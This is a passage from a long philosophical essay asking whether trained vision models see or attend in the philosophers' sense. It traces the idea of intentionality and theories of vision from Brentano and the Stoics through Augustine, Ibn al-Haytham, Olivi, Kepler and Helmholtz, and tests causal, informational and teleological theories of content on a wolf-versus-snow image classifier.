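# Whether trained vision models have intentional states or directed attention

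## What intentional states, attention and vision models are

A vision model is a neural network trained on images, alone or together with text. Such a model may label a photograph of a dog lying on a lawn "dog". A second program can then estimate how much each part of the photograph mattered to that label and overlay the estimates as a heat map, with warm colours on the dog and cold ones on the grass. People who see the map readily say that the model saw the dog and paid attention to it. Seeing a dog means being in a state that is about the dog, and attending to the dog means picking it out from the grass and whatever else is in view.

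An *intentional state* is a state that is about something, such as a perception, a belief or a desire. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*. Attention is a capacity that psychologists study in people and animals, but engineers also use the word for an operation inside many neural networks. If a vision model correctly labels a picture of a dog and a heat map highlights the dog, that does not settle whether the model sees the dog or attends to it, because it is unclear what more seeing and attending require.

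### Intentionality

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. He wrote that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object": to judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love is to love something. He thought physical phenomena have nothing similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* identifies three theses in the passage: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; the objects they are directed at have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and nothing else, have intentionality.

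The claim that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality is usually called Brentano's thesis. If vision models' states are not mental, the thesis implies that they are not intentional either, but whether they are mental is much of what is in dispute. Many philosophers also reject the thesis. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, defends a version of it but reports that most of his contemporaries thought it obviously false. Pains and undirected anxiety seem to be mental without being about anything, and some writers see a primitive, non-mental intentionality in a plant's tendency to move towards light.

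The word "inexistence" is misleading. Crane explains in *Brentano on intentionality* that Brentano meant in 1874 that the object exists *in* the mental act, and was not concerned with objects that fail to exist. He took up that concern in 1911, when he remarked that a person who thinks of something must exist but the thing thought of need not.

Intentional states are states that are about something, and they need not involve intending to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality in Ancient Philosophy* makes this distinction at the outset because the ordinary sense of "intentional" suggests otherwise. Someone who notices a dog may intend nothing, but the perception is still about the dog. So a model need not have plans or goals to be a candidate for intentional states.

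Philosophers disagree about whether intentional states must be conscious. Brentano held that all mental phenomena are conscious, but most philosophers now treat intentionality and conscious experience as separate problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes an experiment in which subjects saw two drawings of a house, identical except that one house was on fire. The burning house fell in the region where the subjects had trouble seeing, and they insisted that the drawings did not differ. When asked which house they would rather live in, they still chose the one that was not burning more often than chance would predict. Some philosophers conclude that a person can have an intentional state with no conscious component. John Searle would resist this conclusion, since he holds that a state must at least be capable of becoming conscious to count as mental. The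 experiment does not quite refute him, because the subjects were conscious people who might have become aware of the fire in better circumstances. If Searle is right, a model that could never be conscious has no intentional states, however accurately it labels images.

### Absence, error and aspect

Philosophers recognise intentional states by features that ordinary physical relations lack. One is that an intentional state can be about something that is not there. A traveller in the desert can seem to see an oasis where there is only hot air and sand, and walk towards it. Swimming in an oasis, by contrast, is a physical relation and requires the oasis to exist.

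A state can also be wrong about something that is there. In *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, the philosopher Anscombe (1981) describes opening her eyes and seeing the black striking surface of a matchbox that stood on end a few inches away. She took it to be three or four feet off, and it looked to her like a thick post, though she knew there could be no such thing in her bedroom. She never believed it was a post, so at least part of the mistake was in how it looked.

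Finally, a state presents its object under one aspect and not another. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man aims at a dark patch against the foliage, which he takes for a stag. The patch is his father's hat, with his father's head in it. "The stag" and "that dark patch" both describe what he was aiming at as he saw it. "His father" does not, even though it is a true description of the target. Anscombe adds indeterminacy as a related feature. A person can see six buttons on a coat, but see a lot of snowflakes through a window without seeing any definite number of them. Similarly, a state might represent a dog but no particular breed, while every actual dog has some definite ancestry.

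Seeing fits these three marks awkwardly. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm turned similar features into tests on the sentences that report mental states, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports of seeing do not obviously pass. Nobody can see what does not exist, and if Jimi Hendrix saw Bob Dylan at Woodstock, then he saw Robert Zimmerman, whether or not he knew that they were the same man. Anscombe answers that "see" has two uses. One requires the thing to be there, as when someone objects that you can't have seen a lion because there wasn't one. The other reports how things look, as when an oculist testing for a squint asks whether the patient sees the bird in the nest, although the bird and the nest are on separate cards. The three marks belong to this second use. A model's successes are therefore poor evidence of intentionality, since the two uses agree on a clear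 photograph of a dog.

### Content, misrepresentation and borrowed meaning

A state's *content* is what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes contents in the sense of what is inside something, such as a bucket, from contents in the sense of what something conveys, such as a newspaper story. Most current philosophy of perception uses the second sense, and identifies the content of an experience with the conditions under which the experience would be accurate. Suppose you look into a mirror without realising it, and a red fish seems to be in front of you when it is behind you. Your experience would be accurate only if there were a red fish in front of you. There is none, so the experience *misrepresents*, meaning that it represents something as being so when it is not.

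Something can mislead without misrepresenting. A car in the driveway may mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, but the car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Some philosophers think perceptual experience is similar. Charles Travis, for example, argues that seeing merely presents a piece of the surroundings, and that accuracy comes in only when the perceiver takes what is presented to be one way or another. The majority view, that experience itself can be accurate or inaccurate, is more useful for examining a machine because it gives us something definite to look for, namely a state with conditions under which it would be incorrect. But a wrong output isn't enough to establish that a model has such a state. When a classifier outputs "dog" for a photograph of a fox, an engineer marks the output as an error by comparing it with a label that a person chose. That shows the output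 is wrong by the engineer's standard, but it doesn't by itself show that anything inside the model misrepresented the fox as a dog.

The distinction between *original* and *derived* intentionality addresses this gap. A printed word or a signpost is about something only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, as many philosophers suppose beliefs and perceptions are. The word "dog" on the screen has derived intentionality, which comes from how English speakers use the word. The dispute is over the states that led to the word. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp distinction here, arguing that natural selection produced even our own original intentionality.

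Simple instruments show why the dispute is hard to settle. A fuel gauge carries information about the petrol in the tank, and a compass about the direction of the North Pole, whether or not anybody looks at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if carrying information is just lawful correlation, it is hard to explain how an instrument could ever misrepresent. Theories of content are attempts to specify what representation requires beyond correlation.

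### Attention

Attention can be provisionally defined as selecting some things over others for further processing, but this definition is too broad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that the light receptors in the retina select certain wavelengths for further processing, which nobody counts as attention. *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention* uses natural selection to make a similar point. Psychologists usually use the term more narrowly, for a subject mentally selecting a target in order to respond to it, for instance by reaching for it or remembering it. The broad definition is still a good starting point for machines because it does not presuppose a subject or a mind. A process must meet it to count as attention, but meeting it is not enough.

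Attention is *top-down* when a task, a goal or an expectation drives it, and *bottom-up* when the stimulus does. When a person searches for a red E among red Fs and green Es, the task mostly guides their attention, and the search takes longer as the number of other letters grows. People notice a single green E among red ones quickly, almost regardless of how many red letters there are. Some influences on attention fit neither category. For example, people tend to look towards things that have brought them rewards in the past, and fear draws their attention to whatever caused it.

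People can attend to something by moving their eyes, which they do one to three times a second, mostly without noticing. They can also attend without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. In the 1970s Michael Posner developed a way to measure it. The subject stares at a point between two locations, and a cue, such as an arrow, indicates where a target will probably appear. In a typical version the cue is right 80 per cent of the time. Subjects do better after a correct cue than after an uninformative one, and worse after an incorrect one, even though their gaze doesn't move.

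An ordinary image classifier has no gaze to move. It receives the entire photograph at once, so any selection has to happen inside it.

### How engineers build and train a vision model

The photograph enters the model as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first *layer* of the network multiplies these numbers by adjustable factors called *weights*, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and there are often dozens of layers. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each category, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The label is the category with the highest probability.

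At the start the weights are random and the labels are worthless. Training improves them by means of an error signal. For each training image, a program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct label and computes a loss, usually

L = −ln *p*.

If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then calculates, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

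*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂L/∂*w*,

where η is a small step size. It repeats this over a very large number of images. Nobody writes in a rule about ears or fur.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The *activations*, the numbers that the layers compute on the way from pixels to label, vary from one photograph to the next. If a model is ever in a state about the dog in front of the camera, that state is most likely a pattern of activations. The weights are more like a standing disposition to get into such states.

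Four kinds of model recur in the research. A *convolutional classifier* slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image, applying the same test everywhere. Later layers combine the results over larger and larger areas. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a *token*. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph above becomes 196 tokens. An operation called *self-attention* then updates each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens. The name is an analogy, not evidence that the operation is attention in the psychologist's sense.

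*Self-supervised models* can have either of these architectures, but they learn without human labels. The error signal comes from the images themselves, for example from how badly the model fills in hidden patches or how differently it responds to two crops of one photograph. These models are interesting for the question of derived intentionality because nobody specifies which pictures they should call "dog".

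*Vision-language models* take images and text as input and produce text. Typically, one network turns the image into tokens, and a language model processes those tokens along with the text. Developers also build agents from these models. An agent receives a screenshot or camera frame, outputs an action such as a click or a movement, and then receives a new image that depends partly on that action.

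### Content without selection, and selection without content

Having content and selecting are different things, and a simple device may do one without the other. Suppose a small network distinguishes day from night by averaging the brightness of every pixel with equal weight, so that it selects nothing. If devices this simple can have content at all, its output state might represent that it is daytime, which would be correct at noon and incorrect under stadium floodlights at night. A camera program that keeps only the brightest square of each frame for further processing does select, but nothing in it need represent a lamp, the sun, or anything else it could be wrong about.

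Whether the model represents the dog in the photograph and whether it attends to the dog are therefore separate questions. Warm colours over the dog are, at best, evidence about which pixels influenced the label, and they don't show whether any state of the model represents a dog. The correct label is weak evidence about selection, because a model that relied on lawns to predict dogs could produce it with the warm colours spread over the grass. The two questions are most clearly separate on the loose definition of attention. On the psychologist's narrower definition, a subject mentally selects a target, and it is hard to see how anything could do that without representing the target in some way. If so, a model might have states with content and no attention, but it could not attend to the dog without having a state about it.

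## Directed seeing, from visual rays to Helmholtz

The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *intentio*, which is related to some of the oldest technical terms in the theory of vision. In the third century BCE, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held that people see using *pneuma*, a hot, breath-like gas that passes through the optic nerve to the pupil. There it puts the air under tension, forming a cone with its tip at the eye and its base on the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Chrysippus's words for this stretching, *enteinein* and *entasis*, are cognate with the Latin *intendere* and *intentio*. Augustine adapted the Stoic theory, later scholastics cited him, and Brentano revived the scholastics' term.

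The encyclopedia warns against relying on word histories because a shared word doesn't guarantee a shared idea. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato had already compared someone who believes falsely to a bad archer whose shot goes wide, without relying on any theory of the eye. But for many centuries, the most detailed arguments about how a mind could be directed at a thing were about how people see.

### Augustine's third factor

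Augustine (354–430) discussed vision in *On the Trinity* because he was looking for traces of a three-in-one God in human beings. In the act of seeing a stone or a flame, he distinguished the object, the vision of it, and "the attention of the mind", as New Advent's *On the Trinity (Book XI)* translates *animi intentio*. He held that vision is the sense of sight when an object has given it a form, and that attention applies the sense to the object and keeps it there.

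Augustine thought that seeing requires more than an object and a sense. The object can exist unseen, and the sense can exist without seeing anything, since a sighted person in the dark still has something that a blind person lacks. A third thing, attention, must therefore bring the two together and hold them together. He argued that attention belongs to the mind alone, because blindness destroys the sense but leaves the desire to see undiminished.

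The argument from blindness shows that wanting to see differs from being able to see. It is weaker evidence that every act of seeing needs the will, because a person facing a flame with open eyes seems to see it whether they want to or not.

Augustine thought that the object, rather than attention, supplies the form. In his view, an object shapes the sense only while it is present, as a ring pressed into water shapes the water only while it is there. We can't normally tell the form in the sense from the form of the object, but he offered two observations to show that the form in the sense exists. After we look at a light and shut our eyes, colours linger, sometimes in the pattern of a window lattice. A single lamp flame can also look double. The will can also turn the mind's eye from present objects to memory. If it turns completely, he wrote, the likeness can be so exact that a person cannot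 tell by reason whether the body is outside or only in thought. The same *intentio* therefore directs a person to both present and absent things.

Augustine used *intentio* more broadly than we now use "attention". According to Karfíková's *Attention in Augustine* (2021), its most basic sense is the life-giving presence of the soul in the body, which intensifies when the soul concentrates on a particular thing. Silva, in *Intentionality in Medieval Augustinianism*, similarly argues that the soul is already directed at the world in a general way before any object affects the senses. On this reading, a living perceiver can be directed at the world without being directed at any particular thing in it.

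### Rays going out and forms coming in

Extramission theories hold that seeing reaches out from the eye. Lička (2020), in *The Visual Process*, finds four general tenets in them:

- The perceiver extends outward to the object, usually by emitting a very fine material such as an inner fire, a ray or pneuma.
- The eye acts first, and the process does not begin with the object affecting it.
- Seeing consists in making contact with the object, much as touch does. The Stoics compared it to a blind man's use of a stick, and Hipparchus compared the rays to hands.
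- Geometry describes the process, with a cone that has its apex in the eye and its base on the object.

Euclid, Ptolemy and al-Kindi accepted all four. Platonists generally did not use the geometry, which affected what they could explain. A follower of Euclid would say that distant things look indistinct because the angle between the outermost rays of the cone is small, whereas a Platonist would say that the ray weakens as it stretches.

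Intromission theories, held by the ancient atomists and Aristotle's followers, reverse the direction, so that the object acts and the eye receives something from it. In the Aristotelian version, an object's colour alters a transparent medium such as air, which in turn alters the eye. Aristotelians thought this alteration happens all at once, while a ray would need time to travel.

Some authors are hard to classify as extramissionists or intromissionists. Galen described something going out from the eye and something coming back, so Lička places him between the two. Gross (1981), in *Ibn al-Haytham on Eye and Brain, Vision and Perception*, counts him as an intromissionist. Augustine's position is more disputed. Many medieval and modern readers have taken him for an extramissionist, and in one sermon he spoke of a ray from the eye that reaches a distant column as soon as it reaches a man standing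 nearby. But Kalderon, in *Perception and Extramission in De quantitate animae*, argues that Augustine rejected the theory in that early dialogue. Augustine concluded there that in seeing, a perceiver is affected where they are not. Extramission would conflict with this conclusion, because a ray that carried the power of sensing out to the object would put part of the perceiver where the object is.

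Kalderon thinks that much of Augustine's outward-going language describes what looking is like. When someone attends to a column, their attention seems to be at the column, even if nothing has left their eyes. (Psychologists have offered a similar explanation for modern adults' belief that something leaves the eyes.) If Kalderon is right, a writer could describe sight as going outward without holding a false theory of the eye.

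### The coin on the floor

The extramissionists' best argument was about attention. Nemesius of Emesa, a late fourth-century bishop, reported an example from the "geometricians" in which a person sees a floor but does not notice a small coin on it until they direct their attention to the coin.

A person can look at a floor and not immediately see a coin lying in plain view. This is hard to explain if seeing is only undergoing the effects of objects on the eye, because the coin and the floor around it affect the eye at the same time. An extramissionist could answer that the power of sight is greatest along the axis of the visual cone, the line through its middle, and that the person sees the coin when the axis lands on it. Medieval readers interpreted Euclid's statement that nothing is seen whole at once in the same way. On their reading, the axis moves over an object so quickly that we think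 we see all of it together.

On the strictest version, we see only one point at a time, which makes it hard to explain how the person saw the floor. The geometricians in Nemesius had a milder version that used both eyes. In their version, things look exact where the rays of the two eyes meet, and other things within the rays' reach look less exact.

The example is good evidence that an object can affect the eye without being noticed, but not that anything leaves the eye. The explanation needs only an axis that moves and a sensitivity that varies, and an intromissionist can accept both.

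Albert the Great, a Dominican, leaned towards extramission in his earliest works but turned against it in *De homine*, finished around 1242. He argued that a small eye could not produce a body long enough to reach the stars. If sight depended on such rays, two people facing each other could not see each other, because their rays would collide, and air and water would need empty pores to let the rays through. He also argued that if the eye were the first cause of seeing, we could send out and withdraw our rays as we pleased, but we have to see what is in front of us.

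Albert also objected to scanning. If the axis took in a surface point by point, it would never reach every point, and the whole floor we seem to see would be something we had fabricated from partial views.

Albert's opponents could also ask why we don't see the things behind us, if their colours alter the air too. He replied that light acts in straight lines. The lines from the object to the eye make up the visual cone, so he could keep the geometers' results without their visual rays.

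Albert had to concede more to explain the coin. He distinguished two steps in seeing. First the power of sight apprehends the form that the object has impressed in the eye. Then it "directs" (*dirigit*) that form to the thing, either to the whole floor or to one part of it after another, and the person sees the coin on reaching the part where it lies. The first step is passive, as an Aristotelian would want, but the second is something the perceiver does. The second step also makes the form the means by which the perceiver apprehends an external thing, which is a new role for it, and having the coin's form in the eye is no longer enough to see the coin.

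### Ibn al-Haytham on glance and scrutiny

Two centuries before Albert, Ibn al-Haytham (965–1040), known to Latin writers as Alhacen, developed a theory of vision that allowed for both reception and activity. Smith (2001), in *Alhacen's Theory of Visual Perception*, dates Ibn al-Haytham's *Book of Optics* to between 1028 and 1038. Albert mentioned him only in passing, because Latin scholars were just beginning to absorb his work.

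Ibn al-Haytham held that every point of an illuminated object sends out light and colour along every available straight line. This is a problem for intromission, because light from every point of the object then falls on every part of the eye and should cause confusion. Like Galen, he thought the lens was the sensitive part of the eye, and he proposed that it registers only the rays that meet its surface at right angles. The other rays bend and are too weak to perceive. Each point of the object sends only one perpendicular ray to the lens, so the lens receives an arrangement of points that matches the object.

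That selection is purely geometrical, and the perceiver plays an active part only afterwards. A person who sees an apple at a glance takes in its shape and colours without recognising it as an apple. When the person scrutinises it, the faculty of judgement compares it with apples seen before and recognises it. Gross emphasises that for Ibn al-Haytham this involves memory and a series of inferences too fast for us to perceive. Someone could therefore glance over a floor and still have to scrutinise it to find the coin.

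Gross also credits Ibn al-Haytham with being the first to recognise how important eye movements are to perception. That seems too generous, because some extramissionists had already stressed them. Ibn al-Haytham's advance was to explain the order of what enters the eye without supposing that the eye sends anything out, and to attribute comparison and judgement to the mind.

### Bacon's compromise

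Roger Bacon, an English Franciscan writing in the 1260s, adopted most of Ibn al-Haytham's optics but still held that the eye emits something. He believed that everything constantly spreads likenesses of itself, which he called *species*, into its surroundings. Objects send their species to the eye, and he reasoned that the eye sends out species too.

Bacon thought that a living organ is nobler than an inanimate thing, and that the species of a stone are not fit to act on it unaided. The eye therefore emits its own species, which "ennoble" the medium and so prepare the stone's species to act on the eye. The eye's species do not touch the stone or bring anything back from it. Some historians see this emission as a leftover from Bacon's respect for older authorities. Lička takes it more seriously, as a solution to a metaphysical problem about how lower things can affect higher ones. On either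 view, the emission does not explain why a person sees an object now but did not see it a moment ago.

Bacon explained this with the axis of the cone. He held that we see many things at once but see with certainty only what lies on the axis. As the eye moves, the axis passes over an object and we see its parts with certainty one after another, which takes time. On this account, the coin is visible from the start, but indistinctly, and Albert's objection about piecing the floor together from separate points no longer applies.

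### Olivi's directed sight

Peter John Olivi (c. 1248–1298), a Franciscan from southern France, thought that all such accounts introduced attention too late. He pointed out that a sleeper's ears receive the same impressions as those of someone awake, yet the sleeper does not hear, and that people absorbed in something miss what is right in front of them. He concluded that a power such as sight cannot act until it has turned towards an object. He called this turning *aspectus* and considered it a precondition of seeing, whereas Albert had treated attention as a way of ordering impressions already received.

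The examples do not settle the matter between Albert and Olivi, because Albert could say that the sleeper receives forms but fails to direct them. Olivi's deeper reason was his metaphysical belief that the soul is free and superior to material things, and that material things therefore could not produce its acts.

Olivi criticized bodily rays as severely as Albert had. If a ray were part of our body, he argued, we would feel every cold wind it passed through. But *Attention, Perceptual Content, and Mirrors* (Lička 2017) shows in detail that he thought the ray was a good model of attention. Olivi called the paths that attention takes "virtual rays". In his account, nothing leaves the eye. Attention involves effort and tends outward, and it comes to rest on an object when it meets one. The power of sight produces an act of seeing only after that. The object determines what the act is of but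 does not produce it, so Olivi called the object the "terminative cause".

Olivi's account seems circular, because I would need to have perceived the coin already in order to fix my attention on it. Lička replies on Olivi's behalf that attention can start out undetermined. A person opens their eyes and scans until the coin stops the scanning. Olivi thought that such attention could exist even without an external object. This avoids the circle, but the coin then has to stop the attention without acting on the soul in the ordinary way. Lička suggests that the seeing depends on the coin because it would not have occurred had the coin been absent, but this does not explain how the dependence comes about.

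A flash of lightning is a hard case for Olivi because it seems to seize our attention. He allowed that the flash's impression on the eyes can affect the soul indirectly, through the soul's connection with the body. But he insisted that we see the flash only when we direct our attention to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter John Olivi*.

Olivi also argued against inner likenesses. If a likeness of the coin could represent the coin to me only when I attended to it, I would perceive the likeness first, and it would "veil the thing" instead of revealing it. He therefore held that the act of seeing itself represents the coin, with no image in between. The argument depends on the premise that a likeness can represent something only if we attend to it. His opponents could reply that we see by means of the likeness without perceiving it.

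Olivi thought that every natural agent has an *aspectus*, a directedness towards what it acts on. Someone who throws a stone, for example, gives the stone a direction towards a target. Seeing differs in that it also represents what it is directed at. Olivi therefore did not consider directedness alone a mark of the mental, though Brentano later did.

### Kepler's image

In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler gave a much better account of what happens inside the eye. *Os fundamentos da óptica geométrica de Johannes Kepler* describes how he combined Felix Platter's anatomy with an analogy between the eye and a dark chamber that light enters through an opening. Light from each point of an object spreads over the front of the eye, and refraction brings it back together at one point on the retina, forming a picture of the scene. Kepler therefore did not need to discard the slanting rays, as Ibn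 al-Haytham had done.

The picture on the retina was upside down, which troubled Kepler. Ibn al-Haytham had found an inverted image so unacceptable that he assumed an extra refraction behind the lens to prevent it. But the picture preserved the arrangement of points in the object, which was a strong argument that this arrangement mattered to whatever used the picture (Hektoen International, 2019). The theory of the brain that Kepler inherited from Galen was hard to reconcile with this idea.

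Kepler did not try to explain what used the retinal picture. Perhaps, he wrote, it travels into the brain to appear before the tribunal of the soul, or perhaps the soul sends the visual faculty out to the retina to meet it, like an official of the court. As translated in *Kepler on the camera eye*, he wrote, "this, I say, I will leave to the Physicists to discuss." He explained that optics stops at the opaque wall at the back of the eye. His two suggestions repeat, on a smaller scale, the old dispute over whether the image goes in or the power of sight comes out. The coin raises the same difficulty as before, because its picture is on the retina whether or not the person has noticed it.

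### Helmholtz on inference and attention

Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894), a German physiologist and physicist, held that sensations are effects of external causes and serve as signs of those causes without having to resemble them. The perceiver has to interpret these signs, and Helmholtz called the interpretation *unconscious inference* because it reaches conclusions about objects as reasoning does, but without our noticing any steps.

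Pressing gently on the outer corner of a closed eye produces a patch of light that seems to lie towards the nose. The pressure stimulates the outer part of the retina, which light normally reaches from the nasal side, so the perceiver wrongly concludes that the light is on that side. The patch still appears there when the perceiver knows that a finger is causing it. On Helmholtz's account, the same process that produces accurate perception produces such errors when the stimulation has an unusual cause.

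This resembles Ibn al-Haytham's idea of imperceptible inferences. Helmholtz cited him on other matters, including why the moon looks larger near the horizon, but Gross leaves open how much Helmholtz knew about this idea.

Helmholtz also collected cases in which people fail to notice their own sensations. Objects much nearer or farther than the point we are looking at produce double images, as Augustine's lamp flame did, and people are astonished when someone first draws their attention to this doubling. Some patients gradually lose the sight of one eye and don't discover it until they happen to close the other.

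To study attention, Helmholtz looked into a dark box of printed letters. He kept his eyes on a faintly lit pinhole and decided beforehand to attend to another part of the field. An electric spark then lit the letters too briefly for his eyes to move. He could make out letters in the region he had chosen, but not elsewhere. Lancaster University's *Covert attention* credits him with discovering this ability to attend to one place while looking at another, which Posner later measured with cues.

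The result counts against the geometricians' explanation of the coin. They held that attention follows the axis of sight, but in Helmholtz's box the axis stayed on the pinhole while his attention was elsewhere. Bacon's view that the moving axis certifies what we see needs a similar correction. The result fits Albert's and Olivi's views better, because both attributed the directing of sight to the power of sight rather than the position of the eye. The timing may not favour Olivi over Albert. Helmholtz chose his region while the box was dark, before any letter could affect his eyes, but his choice might have taken effect only later, on the impressions the spark left behind, and Albert could accept that.

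## How a network's internal state could be about something

Pressing on an eye can make a person see a patch of light. Helmholtz counted this as an error about light, not as an accurate sign of a finger, which presupposes that a sensation stands for its usual cause rather than for everything that ever produces it. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have tried to explain what makes a state stand for one particular thing without assuming that somebody interprets it. They had brains in mind, but we can try applying their theories to a vision model.

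Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell wolves from dogs, using 500 photos of each. Snow appears in 480 of the wolf photos and 20 of the dog photos. One unit in the network comes to fire exactly when a photo shows snow, and its firing pushes the output towards "wolf". When someone shows the trained model a husky on snow, the unit fires and the model outputs "wolf".

The output is wrong by the engineers' standard, but whether the unit is also wrong depends on what its firing represents. If it represents a wolf, the unit has misrepresented the husky, but if it represents snow, the unit is correct and the error occurs later, when the network uses the snow to produce the label "wolf".

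Many philosophers think representation requires the capacity to misrepresent, so they would object to a theory on which the unit could never be wrong. Some think that even a successful theory of representation would leave intentionality unexplained. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget argued in 2023 that philosophers have not made much progress in explaining it. Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, replies that representational theories already explain a good deal, and that only conscious states require an appeal to consciousness. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that these theories may explain the representations that brain scientists talk about, but that this may not be the aboutness we notice when we see a blue cup. They think misrepresentation can occur without intentionality. If so, a theory could establish whether the unit represents wolves or snow without establishing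 whether it has an intentional state.

### Information and causes

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Consider a unit that fires for exactly the half of the training photos that show snow. When it fires, the probability that the photo shows a wolf rises from 0.5 to 0.96 (480/500), and when it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.04 (20/500). The unit therefore carries about 0.76 bits of information about whether there is a wolf and one full bit about whether there is snow. The proposal implies that it represents both, as well as the white area in the pixel grid.

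Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find this notion of representation fairly common in machine learning and give a similar example from the brain. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright strip next to a dark one. On the information view, such a cell plausibly represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture at once. The view also has trouble accounting for error, as it did with the fuel gauge. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for things on the right, although their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

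Switching from correlations to causes does not help by itself. If the unit represents whatever makes it fire, then huskies on snow are part of what it represents, and it cannot misrepresent them. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a fox that, in poor light, causes the brain state we would like to call a representation of a dog. We need a reason to say that the state means "dog", which makes it false in this case, rather than "dog or fox", which would make it true.

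Fred Dretske set a stricter standard. He held that a state *indicates* something only if the probability of that thing, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. When the unit fires, the probability of snow is 1 but the probability of a wolf is only 0.96, so the unit indicates snow and not wolves. Because a state cannot indicate something falsely, Dretske added that a state *represents* what it has the function of indicating. It acquires this function when a process recruits it to indicate that thing and to cause a movement. If an output counts as a movement, training recruited a unit that indicated snow, so the unit represents snow, and does so correctly for the husky photo.

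The verdict that the unit indicates snow rather than wolves depends on 20 training photographs of dogs in snow. Dretske allowed indication to rest on local regularities. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as nothing else in the neighbourhood rings doorbells, but not if squirrels start ringing them. Without those 20 photographs, the unit would have fired during training only when a wolf was present. It would then have indicated wolves as well as snow, at least within the training set, and we could not have used Dretske's condition to determine which of the two it represents.

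In his earlier work, Dretske held that a state's content is fixed by what it responds to while a teacher is training the learner, and that mistakes become possible afterwards. Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which a creature stops learning. This objection has less force against a network whose engineers freeze its weights, since its training ends at a definite step. Fodor's other objection is more serious. Suppose a pupil who has just learned "dog" sees a fox and responds with "dog". The fox would have produced the same response a minute before the lessons ended, so we could equally say that the pupil learned "dog or fox". If we choose "dog" because that is what the teacher meant to teach, the content comes from the teacher's intentions. The classifier has the same problem, because 20 dogs on snow made the unit fire during training, and only the engineers' intentions favour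 "wolf" over "wolf or dog on snow".

Another question is why the unit should represent snow, which is distal, rather than the white pixels, which are proximal. Dretske raised this problem with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down to the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. That looks like a mistake about oxygen, but we could also say that their magnets correctly indicate the local magnetic field. For a while Dretske held that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect a thing has states about the thing itself. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, which leaves a finite list of proximal patterns for each state to represent. For a network with frozen weights, the list is fixed when training stops. Dretske later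 stopped requiring such learning for a state to have any content at all, which reopened the question of how a state could be about anything distal without it.

Fodor's own theory needs neither functions nor a learning period. On this theory, a state means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. Other things cause the state only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on those other things in the same way.
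3. The dependence holds at a single time, so it is not a matter of which link came first.

Wolves fail condition 2 because snow with no wolf in it makes the unit fire, and would still do so if wolves stopped having any effect. Snow meets the condition. The wolves and the husky make the unit fire only because they are standing in snow, and snow would still have its effect if wolves no longer appeared in it. The unit may have come to respond to snow only because wolves appeared with it in training, but condition 3 excludes that history from consideration. The unit therefore means snow, and its response to the husky is correct because the husky is standing in snow.

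The same reasoning creates a problem for Fodor, because it can imply that the unit means a pattern in the pixels rather than snow. Suppose snow makes the unit fire only through one pattern, a broad white area with little texture. If snow turned green overnight, the white pattern would still make the unit fire. If the white pattern stopped making the unit fire, snow would stop making it fire too. By Fodor's conditions, the unit then means the pattern. The encyclopedia calls the assumption of a single sensory pathway unrealistic for a person who sees and hears dogs, but it is less unrealistic for a unit whose only input is a pixel grid. If many patterns can make the unit fire independently, there may be no fundamental law for the others to depend on, in which case the unit would mean nothing.

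Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised another difficulty. A microelectrode could trigger a brain state even if dogs never did. Researchers routinely do something similar to networks when they overwrite a unit's activation. The unit would take the new value even if snow had no effect on it, so on a strict reading snow fails condition 2 as well.

### What the unit is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because hearts became widespread by pumping blood, not by making noise. A diseased heart still has that function even when it can no longer pump. Teleological theories of content, or *teleosemantics*, similarly explain misrepresentation as a failure of something that has a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* compares several versions, two of which have different implications for our unit.

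The usual example is a frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's visual state, such as its prey-catching system, and asks what had to be true on past occasions when using the state helped that system survive. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food in front of it, so on her account the state represents frog food. The state only had to coincide with food often enough to be useful.

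In the classifier, the system that uses the unit is the layer that turns activations into scores. When the unit fired, it pushed the score towards "wolf", which reduced the loss on the 480 photos that showed wolves and increased it on the 20 that didn't. On Millikan's theory, the unit therefore represents that there is a wolf, and it has misrepresented the husky. The probability of 0.96 was too low for Dretske's theory but is high enough for Millikan's.

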